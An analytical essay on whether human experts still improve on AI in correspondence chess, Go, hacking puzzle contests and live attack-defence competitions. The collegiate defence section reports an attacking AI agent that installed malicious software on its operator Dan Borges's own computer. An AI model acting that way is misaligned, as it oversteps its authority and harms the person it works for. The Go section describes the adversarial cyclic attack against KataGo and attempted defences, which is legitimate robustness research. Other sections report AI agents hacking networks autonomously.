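Correspondence players have days to think about each move, so an expert has far more time to find something the engine has missed. Jon Edwards, who won the 32nd world correspondence championship, used to win games this way. *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (Edwards, 2023) gives two examples from before engines switched to neural networks, which learn to evaluate positions from data.

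In the first game, a leading openings book and the engines of the time favoured castling on move 21. That would have left Edwards a pawn ahead, but in an ending that the defender could hold by blocking the dark squares. Edwards moved a rook instead and won a different ending. The engines could not search far enough ahead to tell the two endings apart. In the second game, played in 2017, he prepared a bishop move that seemed to lose a piece. An engine had to search several moves deeper to find that it worked. The former world champion Viswanathan Anand reached the same position a month after the game ended and chose a different move.

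Edwards thinks that neural-network engines have closed off most such chances. He names Leela and Stockfish 16, and says that engines of this kind found serious errors in almost all of his old games. He sees slow manoeuvring in positions with locked pawns as the main hope for humans. He tried this against Sergey Osipov in the world final, planning to lure one of Osipov's pawns down the board, where it would be weak. The next step would have taken more than 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move, which is long enough for a player to claim a draw. Edwards had to change his plan, and the game was drawn on move 119.

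Edwards won the title with a score of +2, meaning two more wins than losses. Hans Berliner had won the fifth championship, decades earlier, with +12. Edwards says that one of his wins came from a clerical error. According to a correspondence player's blog post, *080. Stockfish vs. Stockfish* (2023), 119 of the 136 games in the final were draws. Most of the rest were losses recorded against a player who withdrew, and in another game someone resigned a level position. Of the three genuine decisive games that remained, two were decided by one-move blunders and only one was won through better play. One of the blunders gave Edwards a knight for nothing, and by elimination his other win must have come from the withdrawal.

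The trend has continued in the 34th final, which began in December 2024. By 23 August 2026, players had finished 54% of its games, all of them draws (Tani, 2026, *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner*). Some of the remaining games may still produce a winner, since players tend to agree draws early in level positions and play on where they see chances. Still, entries for the preliminary stage of the championship rose by about 23% in 2026.

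These draws show that there is little left to win, because frequent draws limit any lead, but they don't show that the human adds nothing. The same results would appear if both players improved on their engines by the same amount, or if one improved on them more but never by enough to turn a draw into a win.

The few decisive games show that human involvement introduced mistakes. An engine connected directly to the server would not have entered the wrong move. In a final with three genuine decisive games, two such blunders may have hurt the humans' results more than all their analysis helped.

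### Diligence, opening research or hardware?

Active correspondence chess players disagree about what separates the best from the rest. In *Talking modern correspondence chess*, Nastasio (2018) interviewed Wolff Morrow, a former US correspondence champion then ranked ninth in the country. Morrow had used the same computer since 2008. He thought a player who copied an engine's moves on a powerful machine could earn a fairly decent rating but not a place at the top. He grouped candidate moves by type, such as pawn moves or knight moves, made the engine examine each group, and played through the resulting positions. He also searched opponents' past games for openings in which nobody had properly tested them.

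*080. Stockfish vs. Stockfish*, by a holder of a senior international title in correspondence chess, is much more doubtful. He accepts that an expert who works hard and doesn't overrule the engine in critical positions might make it very slightly stronger. But he would expect virtually no chance of beating a 1200-rated player if both used Stockfish, as long as the opening was sound and Stockfish approved all of the opponent's moves. He had recently drawn both games against an opponent rated 1650 in ordinary chess.

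Morrow's old computer is evidence that hardware didn't decide everything, at least at his level in 2018. Nickel had noticed in 2014 that hardware mattered less than before. Better hardware still helped, but ordinary four-core machines were already playing many endgames without error, so a faster opponent had fewer mistakes to punish. A hardware advantage could still exist among world finalists, whose results differ so little that even a small one could matter.

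Opening research has better support, because so many of the teams' wins in 2014 came with White. But much of this research is done before the game, and it also helps an engine that plays unattended from a prepared opening book. Opening research could therefore explain why some competitors do better than others even if the human edge is zero.

Morrow expected the room for human skill to run out. He said that drawing rates were rising because players had effectively solved various openings, and that within 25 years a cautious player with a strong engine and a good database would in effect play perfect chess. He was less accurate about the engines, doubting that self-taught programs like Leela could catch up with the knowledge in correspondence databases. Five years later, Edwards named Leela as one of the engines that had made winning so hard.

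### The missing experiment

Settling the question would require matches between an expert using an engine and the same engine playing alone, with the same hardware, thinking time and opening book. A third group, of novices using the engine, would show how much of any gain came from expertise. Correspondence events cannot provide this comparison because an AI may not enter them alone. Shoresh and Loewenstein's simulated teams cannot provide it either, because they included no people.

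It is hard to play enough games to measure whether an expert still helps. Suppose 98% of games end in draws and the expert's side wins three-quarters of the rest. That is a lead of only three or four Elo points, and it would take about 800 games to distinguish it from luck with reasonable confidence. One expert could not play that many correspondence games in a career.

Starting from unbalanced positions would help, because more games would have a winner. The organisers could choose openings in which one side is close to winning, and have the opponents play each opening twice, swapping colours. An expert who could win a position that the engine would fail to win, or save one that it would lose, would then have more chances to show it. The test should include locked positions in particular, because Edwards still saw some hope there and Naroditsky also thought engines judged them badly. The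 result would measure the human edge in difficult positions, which may be larger than in ordinary play, where both sides can play for a safe draw.

### Why a person could still beat a top Go program

In Go, players take turns placing stones on a board and capture groups of enemy stones by surrounding them. Programs passed the best humans in the second half of the 2010s. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program solely to beat KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program. This adversary practised against a fixed copy of KataGo and could query its neural network to predict its replies. It won 97% of its games against a 2022 version of KataGo, but played so badly in general that human amateurs could beat it.

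The adversary won with a "cyclic" attack. It builds a small group of stones, lets KataGo surround that group with a ring, and then surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo misjudges the safety of ring-shaped groups and doesn't defend until it is too late, although a human player can easily see the danger. More search did not reliably solve the problem. The adversary could win even when KataGo examined ten million positions a move.

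People could also learn the trick, which an AI had found. In 2023 Kellin Pelrine, an amateur player and one of the researchers, used it to beat several top programs convincingly, with no computer help during the games.

KataGo's developers responded by adding cyclic positions to its training. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence and two others. They measured KataGo's search in visits, roughly the number of positions it examines before each move, and put the threshold for superhuman play at 64 visits.

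The extra training stopped the original adversary. But a retrained adversary beat KataGo's December 2023 version in 65% of games at 4,096 visits, and another used a different trick, getting KataGo to give away two stones for no reason. After the developers added both attacks to the training data, the success rates of those two adversaries fell to 3% and zero. Tseng and colleagues then trained another adversary, which used a larger ring and won 56% of its games against the May 2024 version, even at 65,536 visits.

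For the second defence, the researchers themselves ran nine rounds in which KataGo learned to resist the latest adversary and a new adversary learned to beat the updated KataGo. The last adversary still won 42% of its games at 65,536 visits. Another adversary, trained with less than 5% of the defender's computing power, won 81% at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096, so the defence had made attacks that took little computing power to train less effective against deep search. The third defence replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a vision transformer. That program lost 78% of its games to a retrained adversary at 65,536 visits.

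All three defences increased the resources needed for an attack, but none withstood a newly trained adversary, and a human expert could carry out several of the new attacks by hand. These tests don't cover the larger networks that KataGo's developers began to release in May 2024, so the weakness may have become harder to exploit since.

Go programs were as far beyond human players as chess engines were, so a large lead in average strength does not by itself make human help useless. The value of that help depends on whether the AI still makes errors that a person can recognise, and on how often an opponent can provoke them. KataGo seldom ends up in a dangerous ring against an ordinary opponent, and an amateur who overrode its moves would mostly do harm. But if the opponent knew the cyclic attack, the amateur could watch for a ring and step in only when one formed, and KataGo would probably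 do better with that help.

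## Do expert hackers with AI still beat AI alone at puzzle contests?

In the Jeopardy format, teams solve a fixed set of hacking puzzles with no opponent fighting back. A February 2026 study by Tang and colleagues found that occasional human help could still lift an AI agent from second place to first in a university contest. At an easier event that year, AI could already solve almost everything, so people could add little once the contest began. At a harder final in July, an AI entrant came only 18th.

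Puzzle contests suit AI unusually well. *CTFs in the AI Era* (2026), an account by the security-testing firm Include Security, cites their clear goals, small programs, instant feedback and the many published solutions that models can learn from. Because a submitted answer is either right or wrong, bad advice from a person usually only slows the AI down, whereas a bad override in chess can lose the game. As AI improves, the benefit of adding a human expert should therefore shrink towards zero but not become strongly negative.

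### From second place to first

The university contest had nine easy challenges worth 300 points each, six medium ones worth 500 and two hard ones worth 1,000, for a maximum of 7,700. The people in the study could use three Claude models through a chat assistant. The researchers paired the same three models with four kinds of agent software and gave each pairing up to three attempts per challenge. The agents solved this many of the 17 challenges:

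| Agent software | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.1 | Haiku 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proprietary security agent | 12 | 10 | 3 |
| Claude Code | 11 | 8 | 3 |
| NYU agent | 7 | 4 | 3 |
| Cybench agent | 3 | 2 | 1 |

The proprietary agent scored 4,900 points with Sonnet 4.5, and only one human team did better. It cost about $95 in model fees. Tang and colleagues report that it ran for roughly four hours, although the average times they list for the 17 challenges add up to nearly 15 hours. Claude Code, Anthropic's general-purpose coding agent, scored 4,600 with the same model.

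The researchers then asked the proprietary agent's developers to retry the five challenges it had failed, this time watching it work and stepping in when it went wrong. Together, the developers and the agent solved two more, which raised the score to 5,700, higher than any human team's. The extra 800 points must have come from one easy challenge and one medium one.

None of the other 11 pairings of model and software solved any of these five challenges. The published solve rates imply that 43 human teams competed. Three of the five challenges had no successful human team, and the other two had one each.

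### What the three hints did

Tang and colleagues describe one of the two extra solves in detail. The challenge was a program with a graphical window that revealed the flag when someone entered the right password. The agent tried to run it, but the agent's workspace had only a command line and no display, so the program failed to start. The agent used up its budget trying to fix this. A person with reverse-engineering experience then helped it in three ways:

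- They told the agent to stop trying to run the program and to study its code instead.
- They supplied rockyou.txt, a widely used list of passwords, because a firewall had stopped the agent from downloading it.
- After checking how the program decrypted the flag, they told the agent to look more widely through the code. The agent then found thousands of calls to a random-number function, which it had to reproduce to recover the flag.

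Supplying the password list took little expertise and would have been unnecessary in a better-configured workspace. The missing display was also a fault in the workspace, but seeing that the program did not need to run took some knowledge of reverse engineering. The advice to search more of the code is the clearest example of expert judgement, because no technical fault was limiting the agent at that point.

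The 800 points may overstate how much human help added. The developers retried only the challenges that the agent had failed, so their help could raise the score but never lower it. In a live contest, they would also have had to notice which attempts were going wrong, and a badly timed hint might have distracted an agent that was about to succeed. The retries took place after the contest and gave the agent more time and money. A fair comparison would also have given the agent another try at the same five challenges with the same extra time and money but no hints.

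The hints probably made the difference in the reverse-engineering solve. Luck is unlikely to explain it, since every pairing had already failed that challenge with up to three attempts each. But the people who gave the hints had built the agent, so another specialist might have helped it less.

The models are also more than a year old. In *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round*, Kovacs (2026) reported in December that OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra had beaten the hardest simulated network the UK's AI Security Institute had built so far. A current agent might well solve the same puzzles without hints.

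### Why most human teams finished behind the agent

Only three of the study's 41 participants counted as experts based on self-rated knowledge, and 17 had never entered a CTF. Another 54 people competed without joining the study, so the human scoreboard does not show how well teams with the AI assistant did as a group. The agent's second place is therefore weak evidence about what experts with AI can do.

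The chat assistant also put people at a disadvantage. Participants often copied its commands into their own computers and pasted back the output, work that an agent does by itself. This slowed the AI down, with a typical gap of 23 seconds between a suggested command and the pasted result. People also contributed little judgement, rejecting fewer than 1% of the suggestions after reading them. The contest's puzzle author, who reviewed some of the chats, thought these users had become little more than an interface between the AI and the computer.

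Before the contest, most participants said they would work with the AI by trial and error, but they most often pasted in the whole challenge with an instruction such as "solve this". This could work, though results depended heavily on the quality of the instructions. People with more AI experience succeeded in 62% of the tasks whose outcome was known, compared with 27% for those with less. Novices also received 91% of the AI's safety refusals. One novice had asked for a target's social security number without explaining that it was part of a puzzle.

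On hard challenges, people who knew little about hacking followed wrong ideas for too long, and the agents often failed in the same way. Some of the weakest teams repeatedly gave the AI the same challenge in one conversation, hoping for a better answer. Stronger players gave the AI information it could not observe. For example, one team told it that a server seemed to be delaying its replies on purpose, which pointed the AI towards a plausible line of attack.

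The best teams also became more involved as the contest went on. They began by giving whole challenges to the AI, which collected the easy points, and later broke the remaining challenges into smaller tasks. Weaker teams did the opposite and handed over larger tasks as time passed. The stronger teams' order makes sense because an expert's attention is most useful on the few puzzles that the AI cannot solve.

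Experience with AI partly made up for a lack of hacking knowledge. Among people with little hacking knowledge but plenty of AI experience, 64% reached intermediate or high scores. Among those with neither, 85% solved at most one challenge. Only three people had hacking knowledge but little AI experience, which is too few to show whether hacking knowledge helps someone who cannot direct the AI.

### Do some kinds of puzzle still favour people?

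Tang and colleagues' data only weakly support their conclusion that reverse engineering remains harder for agents and favours human expertise. Averaged over the three reverse-engineering challenges, about 20% of human teams and 17% of agent-model pairings succeeded. But the agents' average includes the weakest models, and the proprietary agent and Claude Code each solved two of the three challenges with Sonnet 4.5.

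Cryptography shows how quickly such differences can change. *Towards Cybersecurity Superintelligence* (Mayoral-Vilches, Rass and colleagues, 2026) gives results for CAI, the hacking agent from the "AI vs Human" contest, on 54 older challenges. People finished the cryptography puzzles in about 1 hour 14 minutes in total, while CAI took 2 hours 39 minutes. People were also faster at "pwn" puzzles, which involve taking control of a running program, often through errors in how it handles memory. In the university contest, however, cryptography was the agents' best category, and four of the 12 pairings solved all three cryptography challenges.

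The two sets of puzzles differ, so the change may not come entirely from better AI. Still, a specialist whose advantage lies in categories where AI is currently weak may not keep it for long. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues expect experts to become supervisors who step in when an agent reaches its limits, much as the developers did when they gave hints.

### Who won NeuroGrid?

AI agents beat most human competitors in two tournaments organised by the research group Palisade, according to The Decoder's *AI agents outperform human teams in hacking competitions*. The cybersecurity-training company Hack The Box ran a later contest, NeuroGrid, in November 2025, and two accounts of it seem to conflict. *Cybersecurity AI*, by CAI's developers at Alias Robotics, reports that their agent won with 41 of 45 flags and calls the Jeopardy format a "solved game". Hack The Box's *Stop Hiring Like It's 2025*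 reports that one human team completed all 36 challenges, while the best AI team completed 32.

CAI could win among the AI teams even though the best human team solved more than any of them, because AI teams and human-only teams had separate scoreboards. The numbers are also consistent, since some challenges had several flags. If CAI's four missing flags came from four different challenges, it completed 32.

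Every AI team failed to solve the same three challenges. *Neurogrid CTF* (0ca, 2025), an account by the developer who finished fifth among the AI teams, identifies them as two pwn puzzles and one about blockchains. The top human team solved all three. If its members could have done the same while working with the best AI agent, they would have added at least three challenges to the agent's 32. This is the best sign of a positive human edge in the NeuroGrid results, although no team tested this combination.

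Some of the AI teams had human help. Hack The Box describes the AI teams as having a "human-in-the-loop". 0ca says nobody solved any of the entry's challenges manually, but 0ca changed models during the event, encouraged agents that had given up and worked interactively with an AI coding tool on five challenges. Some of the AI teams' success may therefore have come from human steering.

Alias Robotics also claims that CAI was 20 times as fast as human teams, but this seems to rest on a mistaken comparison. *Cybersecurity AI* first states that CAI took 64 minutes to reach a score that 0ca, who had entered an AI agent, needed more than 24 hours to reach. It later gives the 24 hours as the time that human teams needed.

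### Did the AI's lead shrink among experts?

Hack The Box found that AI teams solved challenges at 3.2 times the rate of human-only teams overall, but at 1.69 times among the top 5% of each group. It concluded that AI adds less where people are already skilled.

The size of the AI teams' overall lead depends on how it is calculated. Hack The Box divided the AI teams' solve rate by the human teams' rate for each challenge, then averaged those ratios. If AI teams solve one puzzle 40% of the time and human teams solve it 20% of the time, while the rates for a harder puzzle are 5% and 1%, the ratios are 2 and 5, which average 3.5. Yet the AI teams solve only about 2.1 times as many puzzles in total. Among teams that completed at least one challenge, Hack The Box reports solve rates of 27% for AI teams and 16% for human teams, a ratio of about 1.7.

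AI teams' lead is narrower at the top partly because solve rates cannot exceed 100%. If the best human teams solve a puzzle 60% of the time, AI teams can solve it at most 1.67 times as often. The sample is also small. If the top 5% refers to active teams, it compares about six of the 120 AI teams with 48 of the 958 human ones.

None of these ratios measures the human edge, because the human-only teams had no AI and many AI teams had human help.

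Hack The Box's next event, the 2026 Global Cyber Skills Benchmark, belongs to a separate series for companies' security teams. According to Hack The Box's *The AI-Accelerated Cyber Team*, two teams solved every challenge in 2024, three in 2025 and 15 in 2026. The number and mix of challenges changed each year, so the increase could reflect better AI, easier challenges or better-prepared teams.

In 2026, 17 of the top 25 teams had at least one account for an AI agent. Pogorelec (2026) wrote in *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* that the people who "least needed help" were the ones who brought an agent. These accounts earned only 4.6% of all points, but people could also have used AI from their own accounts. Hack The Box accepts that the figures do not prove agents caused the top teams' success.

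Both companies have a commercial interest in how people read these results. Hack The Box sells training, and it advises retaining experts and training staff to use AI. Alias Robotics sells access to an AI model for hacking, and it argues in its paper that AI already dominates these contests. Their basic counts agree, which makes them more trustworthy than either company's conclusions.

### Expert teams at harder events

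Codegate, an international hacking competition in Seoul, let an AI entrant into its final for the first time in July 2026. The AI came 18th in the general division. According to the subheading of the news report *해킹대회 첫 출전한 'AI해커' 성적표 18위···사람 넘기엔 아직* (유, 2026), the strategy of combining several AI models decided who won, so the leading people were evidently using AI too.

Skilled people with AI competed against an AI entrant on the same puzzles, which is closer to the comparison that matters. The people did better, but they may have had stronger models, better software or more computing power. If the winners gained most from running several models at once, some of their lead came from building a better system before the contest, and an AI playing alone could use that system too.

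At the DEF CON hacking conference in August 2026, the South Korean company AUTOCRYPT won the Car Hacking Village's vehicle-security contest. Walford's *AUTOCRYPT Wins 1st Place DEF CON 34 Car Hacking* (2026) reports that 83 teams competed. ThreatCluster's *AUTOCRYPT Secures First Place at DEF CON 34 Automotive Hacking Competition* (2026) reports that the winners used several AI agents to look for weaknesses and finished every challenge in 25 of the 50 hours available. The agents ran on AUTOCRYPT's own security platform, so the win also promotes the company's product. The result shows that experts with AI can solve a difficult set of puzzles, but not how many the same agents would have solved alone. Some challenges involved real vehicles and their control units, where people may be useful simply because they can handle the equipment.

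Include Security wrote earlier in 2026 that AI could not solve most challenges at the hardest contests on its own. At DEF CON in August 2025, AI gave major help with two challenges and was not particularly useful for the rest. Members of Organizers, a semi-retired top team, told the firm that the hardest events still had enjoyable challenges that resisted AI, such as puzzles that depend on poorly documented software internals. They also said that challenge writers now have to anticipate what the next model will be able to do.

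### What happens when everyone can solve everything

The BSides conference in San Francisco runs a contest with easy to medium challenges. In 2025, only the winning team came close to solving them all. In 2026, 16 teams solved them all, and each challenge was solved by at least 25 teams. A writer for Include Security, who competed alone in 2025 and finished fifth, estimated that the same performance without AI would have placed about 75th in 2026.

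The writer set up Claude Code on a $100-a-month subscription and opened a separate session for each challenge, with a simple instruction to solve it. The writer could solve almost every challenge by watching the sessions and occasionally steering them, but still missed the top ten, whose systems detected new challenges, started several agents at once and submitted the flags automatically.

Speed separated the tied teams, and a person reading the output would usually have slowed these systems down. The winning team ran several models in parallel, with another model coordinating them. If one agent got stuck, the coordinator restarted it with useful discoveries from the others. In the university contest, a person's first hint had served much the same purpose by breaking the agent out of an unproductive loop. Software can therefore now provide at least some of the help that experts gave in that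 study.

### When can money replace skill?

Debono's argument that rankings increasingly measure token budgets is easiest to see where luck varies from one attempt to the next. If each independent attempt solves a puzzle with probability p, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

chance of a solve = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If an AI has a 5% chance of solving a puzzle on each attempt, at least one of 14 attempts will succeed about half the time. An expert's hint that raised the chance of a single attempt from 5% to 50% would therefore be worth about 14 unaided attempts. If each attempt cost $5, an opponent could match that hint for about $70. The hint is worth less as attempts get cheaper or models improve.

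But extra attempts don't help if p is zero. An agent that needs a file behind a firewall will fail every attempt until it gets the file or finds another route. Attempts by the same model also aren't fully independent, because they may all repeat the same mistaken idea. Running several different models, as the BSides winners did, makes this less likely but costs more.

In the university contest, money alone did not replace skill in choosing a model and building good software. With the proprietary agent, Opus 4.1 cost more than four times as much as Sonnet 4.5 and solved two fewer challenges. The software mattered even more, since Sonnet 4.5 solved 12 challenges with the proprietary agent and only three with the Cybench agent.

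That kind of advantage may not last, because others can copy the software. The BSides winners published theirs after the event. Once many teams have similar systems that can solve every puzzle, their rankings are more likely to depend on speed, luck and money. The $100 subscription was enough to solve nearly all the BSides puzzles, so the extra spending mainly bought a higher rank among teams that could also solve them.

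Debono also reports that the gap between the best teams and the rest of the top ten has been shrinking at every level of event. This could be because AI makes up for differences in skill, but scores also bunch together when many teams get close to the maximum. The shrinking gap therefore doesn't show that money now decides the order.

### Is the open contest dead?

*The CTF scene is dead* (2026), an essay by the competitor Kabir, argues that the scoreboard in open online contests no longer measures human skill cleanly and that employers should give it less weight. Kabir, who played for leading teams until the end of 2025, dates the change to Claude Opus 4.5, which could solve almost every medium challenge and some hard ones. Teams could start an agent on every puzzle, wait an hour and then work only on what was left. After GPT-5.5, teams that could pay for enough agents could often solve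 even very hard puzzles.

Kabir accepts that elite finals still contain challenges that AI cannot solve, but points out that teams usually have to qualify through easier rounds. If AI agents determine who qualifies, some of the people best able to solve the hardest puzzles may never reach them. A contest could then fail to reward human expertise that would still be valuable in the final.

Others say that beginners can still learn from the puzzles. Kabir answers that watching themselves climb the scoreboard was part of how they learned. If AI fills the upper places, beginners have a reason to rely on it before developing their own judgement, which would make it harder for them to become the experts who can help when an agent gets stuck.

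Some people compare AI in hacking to chess engines, which have not ended competitive chess. Kabir responds that competitive players are not allowed to use engines during games. This overlooks correspondence chess, which allows them. Many correspondence games end in draws, which supports Kabir's worry, but players have kept entering, so a contest can survive after it stops separating competitors well.

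Organisers have tried several ways to make human skill count again. Debono describes contests that gave far more points for the hardest puzzles, so that a team could win by solving one that the AI could not. This works only while such puzzles exist. Debono therefore prefers challenges without a fixed maximum score, and in June 2026 ran one in which teams worked out how a shooting game communicated with its server, then built bots and cheats to beat each other. Debono thought the results reflected each team's effort well, but did not know how to apply the idea to cryptography, web or pwn puzzles. Attack-defence contests are another option, though Debono warns that preparation and tactical tricks can matter more there than finding weaknesses.

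Kabir thinks a ban on AI is almost impossible to enforce in open online events. A ban may be more practical when everyone is in the same place. Hackfest, a Canadian security event, gave AI users and non-users separate scoreboards at its 2026 contest, which drew fewer than 250 people. In *A Look Back on HFCTF 2026 and Where Are We Headed*, the organiser dax (2026) reports that twice as many players signed up for the No-AI side. The organisers had to question teams they suspected of cheating, but not often. Most players preferred the classic Jeopardy format to the other kinds of scoring the organisers tried.

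Both groups at Hackfest had the same challenges, and dax plans to keep doing this because writing a second set would overburden the volunteers. Some AI teams wanted more traps designed to test their agents, while others disliked the few they met. Separate scoreboards protect the contest between people, but they do not show whether experts improve on AI. To measure that, the organisers would need a third scoreboard for agents running unattended, with the same spending limit as the teams that use AI.

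## What changes when the opponent fights back in real time?

A live opponent repairs its own weaknesses while it attacks, so even correct human advice can come too late. In CyberArena, a 2026 competition between AI agents, the top-ranked entrant typically made its first repair 2.3 minutes into a one-hour match. People have more time to contribute in contests that run for days. At the US collegiate cyber defence final in April 2026, six student teams finished ahead of a team of up to 32 AI agents.

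### How a live match works

Machines fought each other in real time before language models could hack. In 2016 DARPA, the US military's research agency, held the Cyber Grand Challenge, an all-machine contest in which systems scanned for targets, installed repairs and competed head to head on an isolated network (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, 2026).

CyberArena runs attack-defence matches between language-model agents. Researchers from 2077AI, UC Berkeley and other institutions entered 12 agents, each a model paired with a harness, and ran 466 valid matches, according to 新浪科技's *网络安全的AlphaGo时刻，或从这466场Agent对局开始* (2026), a Chinese news report.

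Each match has three 20-minute rounds. At the start of each round, the organisers' software plants new flags on both sides and the old ones expire, so an attacker has to break in again to keep scoring. Repairs carry over, so an attack that worked in one round may fail in the next. Defenders may rewrite their code and restart their programs, but they lose points if automated checks find that a service no longer works normally.

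An agent's score has three equally weighted parts: the number of rounds in which it captures the opponent's flag, the number in which it keeps its own, and how well its services stay available. With three rounds, losing a flag once lowers the defender's score by a ninth of the total, or about 11 points out of 100. The defender cannot recover those points, however good its next repair is.

### Solved puzzles become hard again

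CyberArena has 40 puzzles, 14 adapted from well-known attack-defence contests and 26 based on publicly known weaknesses in open-source software. Three leading models first tried them against undefended targets, with two attempts at each. All three solved the same 30. The researchers then looked at how often each model captured the flag on those 30 puzzles in the third round of live matches:

| Model | Undefended target | Third round of a live match |
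|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 52% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 100% | 37% |
| GLM-5.3 | 100% | 35% |

The comparison slightly exaggerates the opponent's effect. The researchers chose these puzzles because every model had solved them, and with only two attempts each, some of those solves were probably lucky. But luck is unlikely to explain drops this large, and the defenders had already had 40 minutes to make repairs by the third round.

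Strong entrants' results need not cluster in a live contest as they do in puzzle contests, because the opponent's defence improves along with the attack. *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (2025) pitted a model called alias1 against GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 in 20-minute attack-defence matches, most of which ended in ties. A year later, CyberArena's two best entrants won 83% and 86% of their matches, while none of the others won more than 59%. Unlike correspondence chess, this format still produces many decisive games, so an expert who improved an agent's play could win more of them.

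Nobody has measured that improvement, because no one helped the agents in CyberArena during play. But modest help could matter at the top, where GPT-5.6 Sol's expected score of 78.6 was only 4.8 points above Claude Opus 5's 73.8. An expert who saved one extra flag in every two matches would add about 5.6 points, if the help did not slow the agent down.

### Why early repairs matter

新浪科技 reported that speed in defence separated the best agents from the rest. GPT-5.6 Sol took a median of 2.3 minutes to make its first repair, while the other models' medians ranged from 3.9 to 12.3 minutes. After losing a flag, GPT-5.6 Sol lost it again in the next round 44% of the time, compared with an average of 62% for the others.

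A slower agent can lose despite good analysis, as Claude Opus 4.8 did in one match against GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-5.6 Sol captured a flag after 0.7 minutes. It repaired the same weakness in its own service after 1.2 minutes, tested the repair with its own attack and fixed a similar problem nearby. Opus 4.8 also found the weakness, along with two variants, but it combined all three repairs and installed them only after 18.9 minutes. GPT-5.6 Sol scored in every round, and Opus 4.8 never captured a flag.

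An experienced person watching Opus 4.8 might have told it to install the first repair immediately and deal with the variants later. Giving that advice takes a few seconds and requires no knowledge of the particular weakness. But the advice would apply to almost any match, so a developer could write it into the harness beforehand, and the agent would follow it without human help.

### How many human decisions fit into a match?

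What changes depends on how long a decision takes. In the university hacking contest that Tang and colleagues studied, people typically took 23 seconds just to run a suggested command and paste back the result. Understanding an unfamiliar service well enough to give useful advice could easily take several minutes.

| Time per decision | Decisions in a 20-minute round | Decisions in a match | Decisions before GPT-5.6 Sol's median first repair |
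|---|---|---|---|
| 23 seconds | 52 | 156 | 6 |
| 2 minutes | 10 | 30 | 1 |
| 5 minutes | 4 | 12 | 0 |
| 10 minutes | 2 | 6 | 0 |

These are upper limits, because they assume that the person never rests or rereads. Someone who needs five minutes per decision could make a dozen in a match, but a fast opponent would have repaired its first weakness before the person made the first one. In the match against Opus 4.8, GPT-5.6 Sol captured a flag before a person could have finished one two-minute decision.

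Approving every action would be worse. The agents called the contest's tools 53,511 times, or about 57 times per agent per match, which is roughly once a minute. If each approval took 23 seconds, an agent would wait for about 22 minutes of the hour-long match, and if each took a minute, it would wait for nearly the whole match.

An agent loses less time to advice if it keeps working until the advice arrives. Even slow advice can help, because repairs carry over to later rounds. Suppose an expert needs 15 minutes to work out a repair that the agent would have missed. The first flag is probably lost by then, but the repair could save the flags in the next two rounds, which together are worth two-ninths of the score.

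The gap between the leader and the others roughly suggests how much such help might improve an agent's score. Advice that lowered an average agent's chance of losing a second flag from 62% to 44% would add about two points to the match score, but that benefit would disappear if waiting for the advice raised the agent's chance of losing another flag by the same 18 percentage points.

### Experts, students and 32 agents

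The National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition is slower and closer to the work of a real security team. Eight students defend a company network against professional attackers, and every team starts with the same configuration. The students must keep websites, mail servers and other services running. They must also complete business tasks, such as setting up a new service or documenting a security policy, according to Stanford Applied Cyber's *Cyber Defense*.

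Ten regional winners and a team of AI agents entered by Anthropic competed in the 2026 final, which Dakota State University won. The agents worked with little help from Anthropic's staff and finished seventh of eleven, according to The Star's *AI and humans battle it out in a cybersecurity showdown* (2026).

Two of the attackers, David Cowen and Evan Anderson, used Claude Code against the AI team. Both sides therefore relied on Anthropic's AI, but only the attackers had experts directing it. The AI team's seventh-place finish doesn't show how much those experts added, because the two sides had different jobs and other attackers faced the student teams. If Cowen and Anderson were better than the other attackers, the AI team had a harder contest than the students did.

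The attackers kept their agents on "a tight leash" by giving them particular tasks and trying to catch serious mistakes, but they did not approve each command and sometimes left the room while the agents worked. During one lunch break, an agent noticed that the defenders had installed new software, used it to break into the machine and shared the access with the other agents. But one of the agents used by Dan Borges, who was attacking a student team, installed malicious software on Borges's own computer to learn what the software did.

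The Star describes seven veterans attacking from a Las Vegas hotel suite. There were roughly 30 attackers in all, according to qweary (2026), who was one of them and in their first year of red-teaming.

In its earlier defence contests, Claude finished 10th of 28 teams in a regional qualifier in February 2025 and 6th of 9 in the regional final in March (Anthropic, 2025). It made some mistakes that a human could easily have caught. For example, one server in the regional contest displayed an animated aquarium whenever someone logged in. The pictures of fish filled Claude's context window, the limited amount of text it could work with at once. Software then summarised the text for a fresh copy of Claude, but the goal of logging in was lost.

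These placings are only a rough guide to progress. In the 2025 qualifier, attackers were less aggressive towards Claude than towards the human teams, and in the regional final Claude did not have to defend physical equipment such as security cameras. The next regional final, in March 2026, seems to have been more equal. *When the Swarm Met the Swarm* (qweary, 2026) reports that 30 to 40 Claude agents had the same network and business tasks as the students. Finishing seventh nationally a month later was also a better result than finishing sixth regionally, because the students in the national final had all won their regions.

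### Does a whole network give people more time?

Breaking into a company's network usually takes many steps, which gives defenders more chances to notice. In their review of earlier work, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues note that a team of AI agents called ARTEMIS outperformed nine of ten human participants at finding weaknesses in a live university network of about 8,000 machines. One person still did better than ARTEMIS, but the people and the AI worked separately, and no AI defender opposed them.

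Researchers can test such attacks more safely on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks built for practice. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) spent five months building its hardest one, Zero Energy, with the security firm SpecterOps. Earlier AISI ranges had contained a deliberate way in, but this one did not. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra still broke into it in all 12 attempts without human help. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the times and costs:

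| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 runs | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The model that led CyberArena failed every time here, so CyberArena's repair times already come from an older generation of AI. The fastest successful run took 5 hours 18 minutes, long enough for a human security team to make more than 60 five-minute decisions if it notices the attack early. The median run left time for about 185 such decisions, down from about 510 with GPT-6 Astra.

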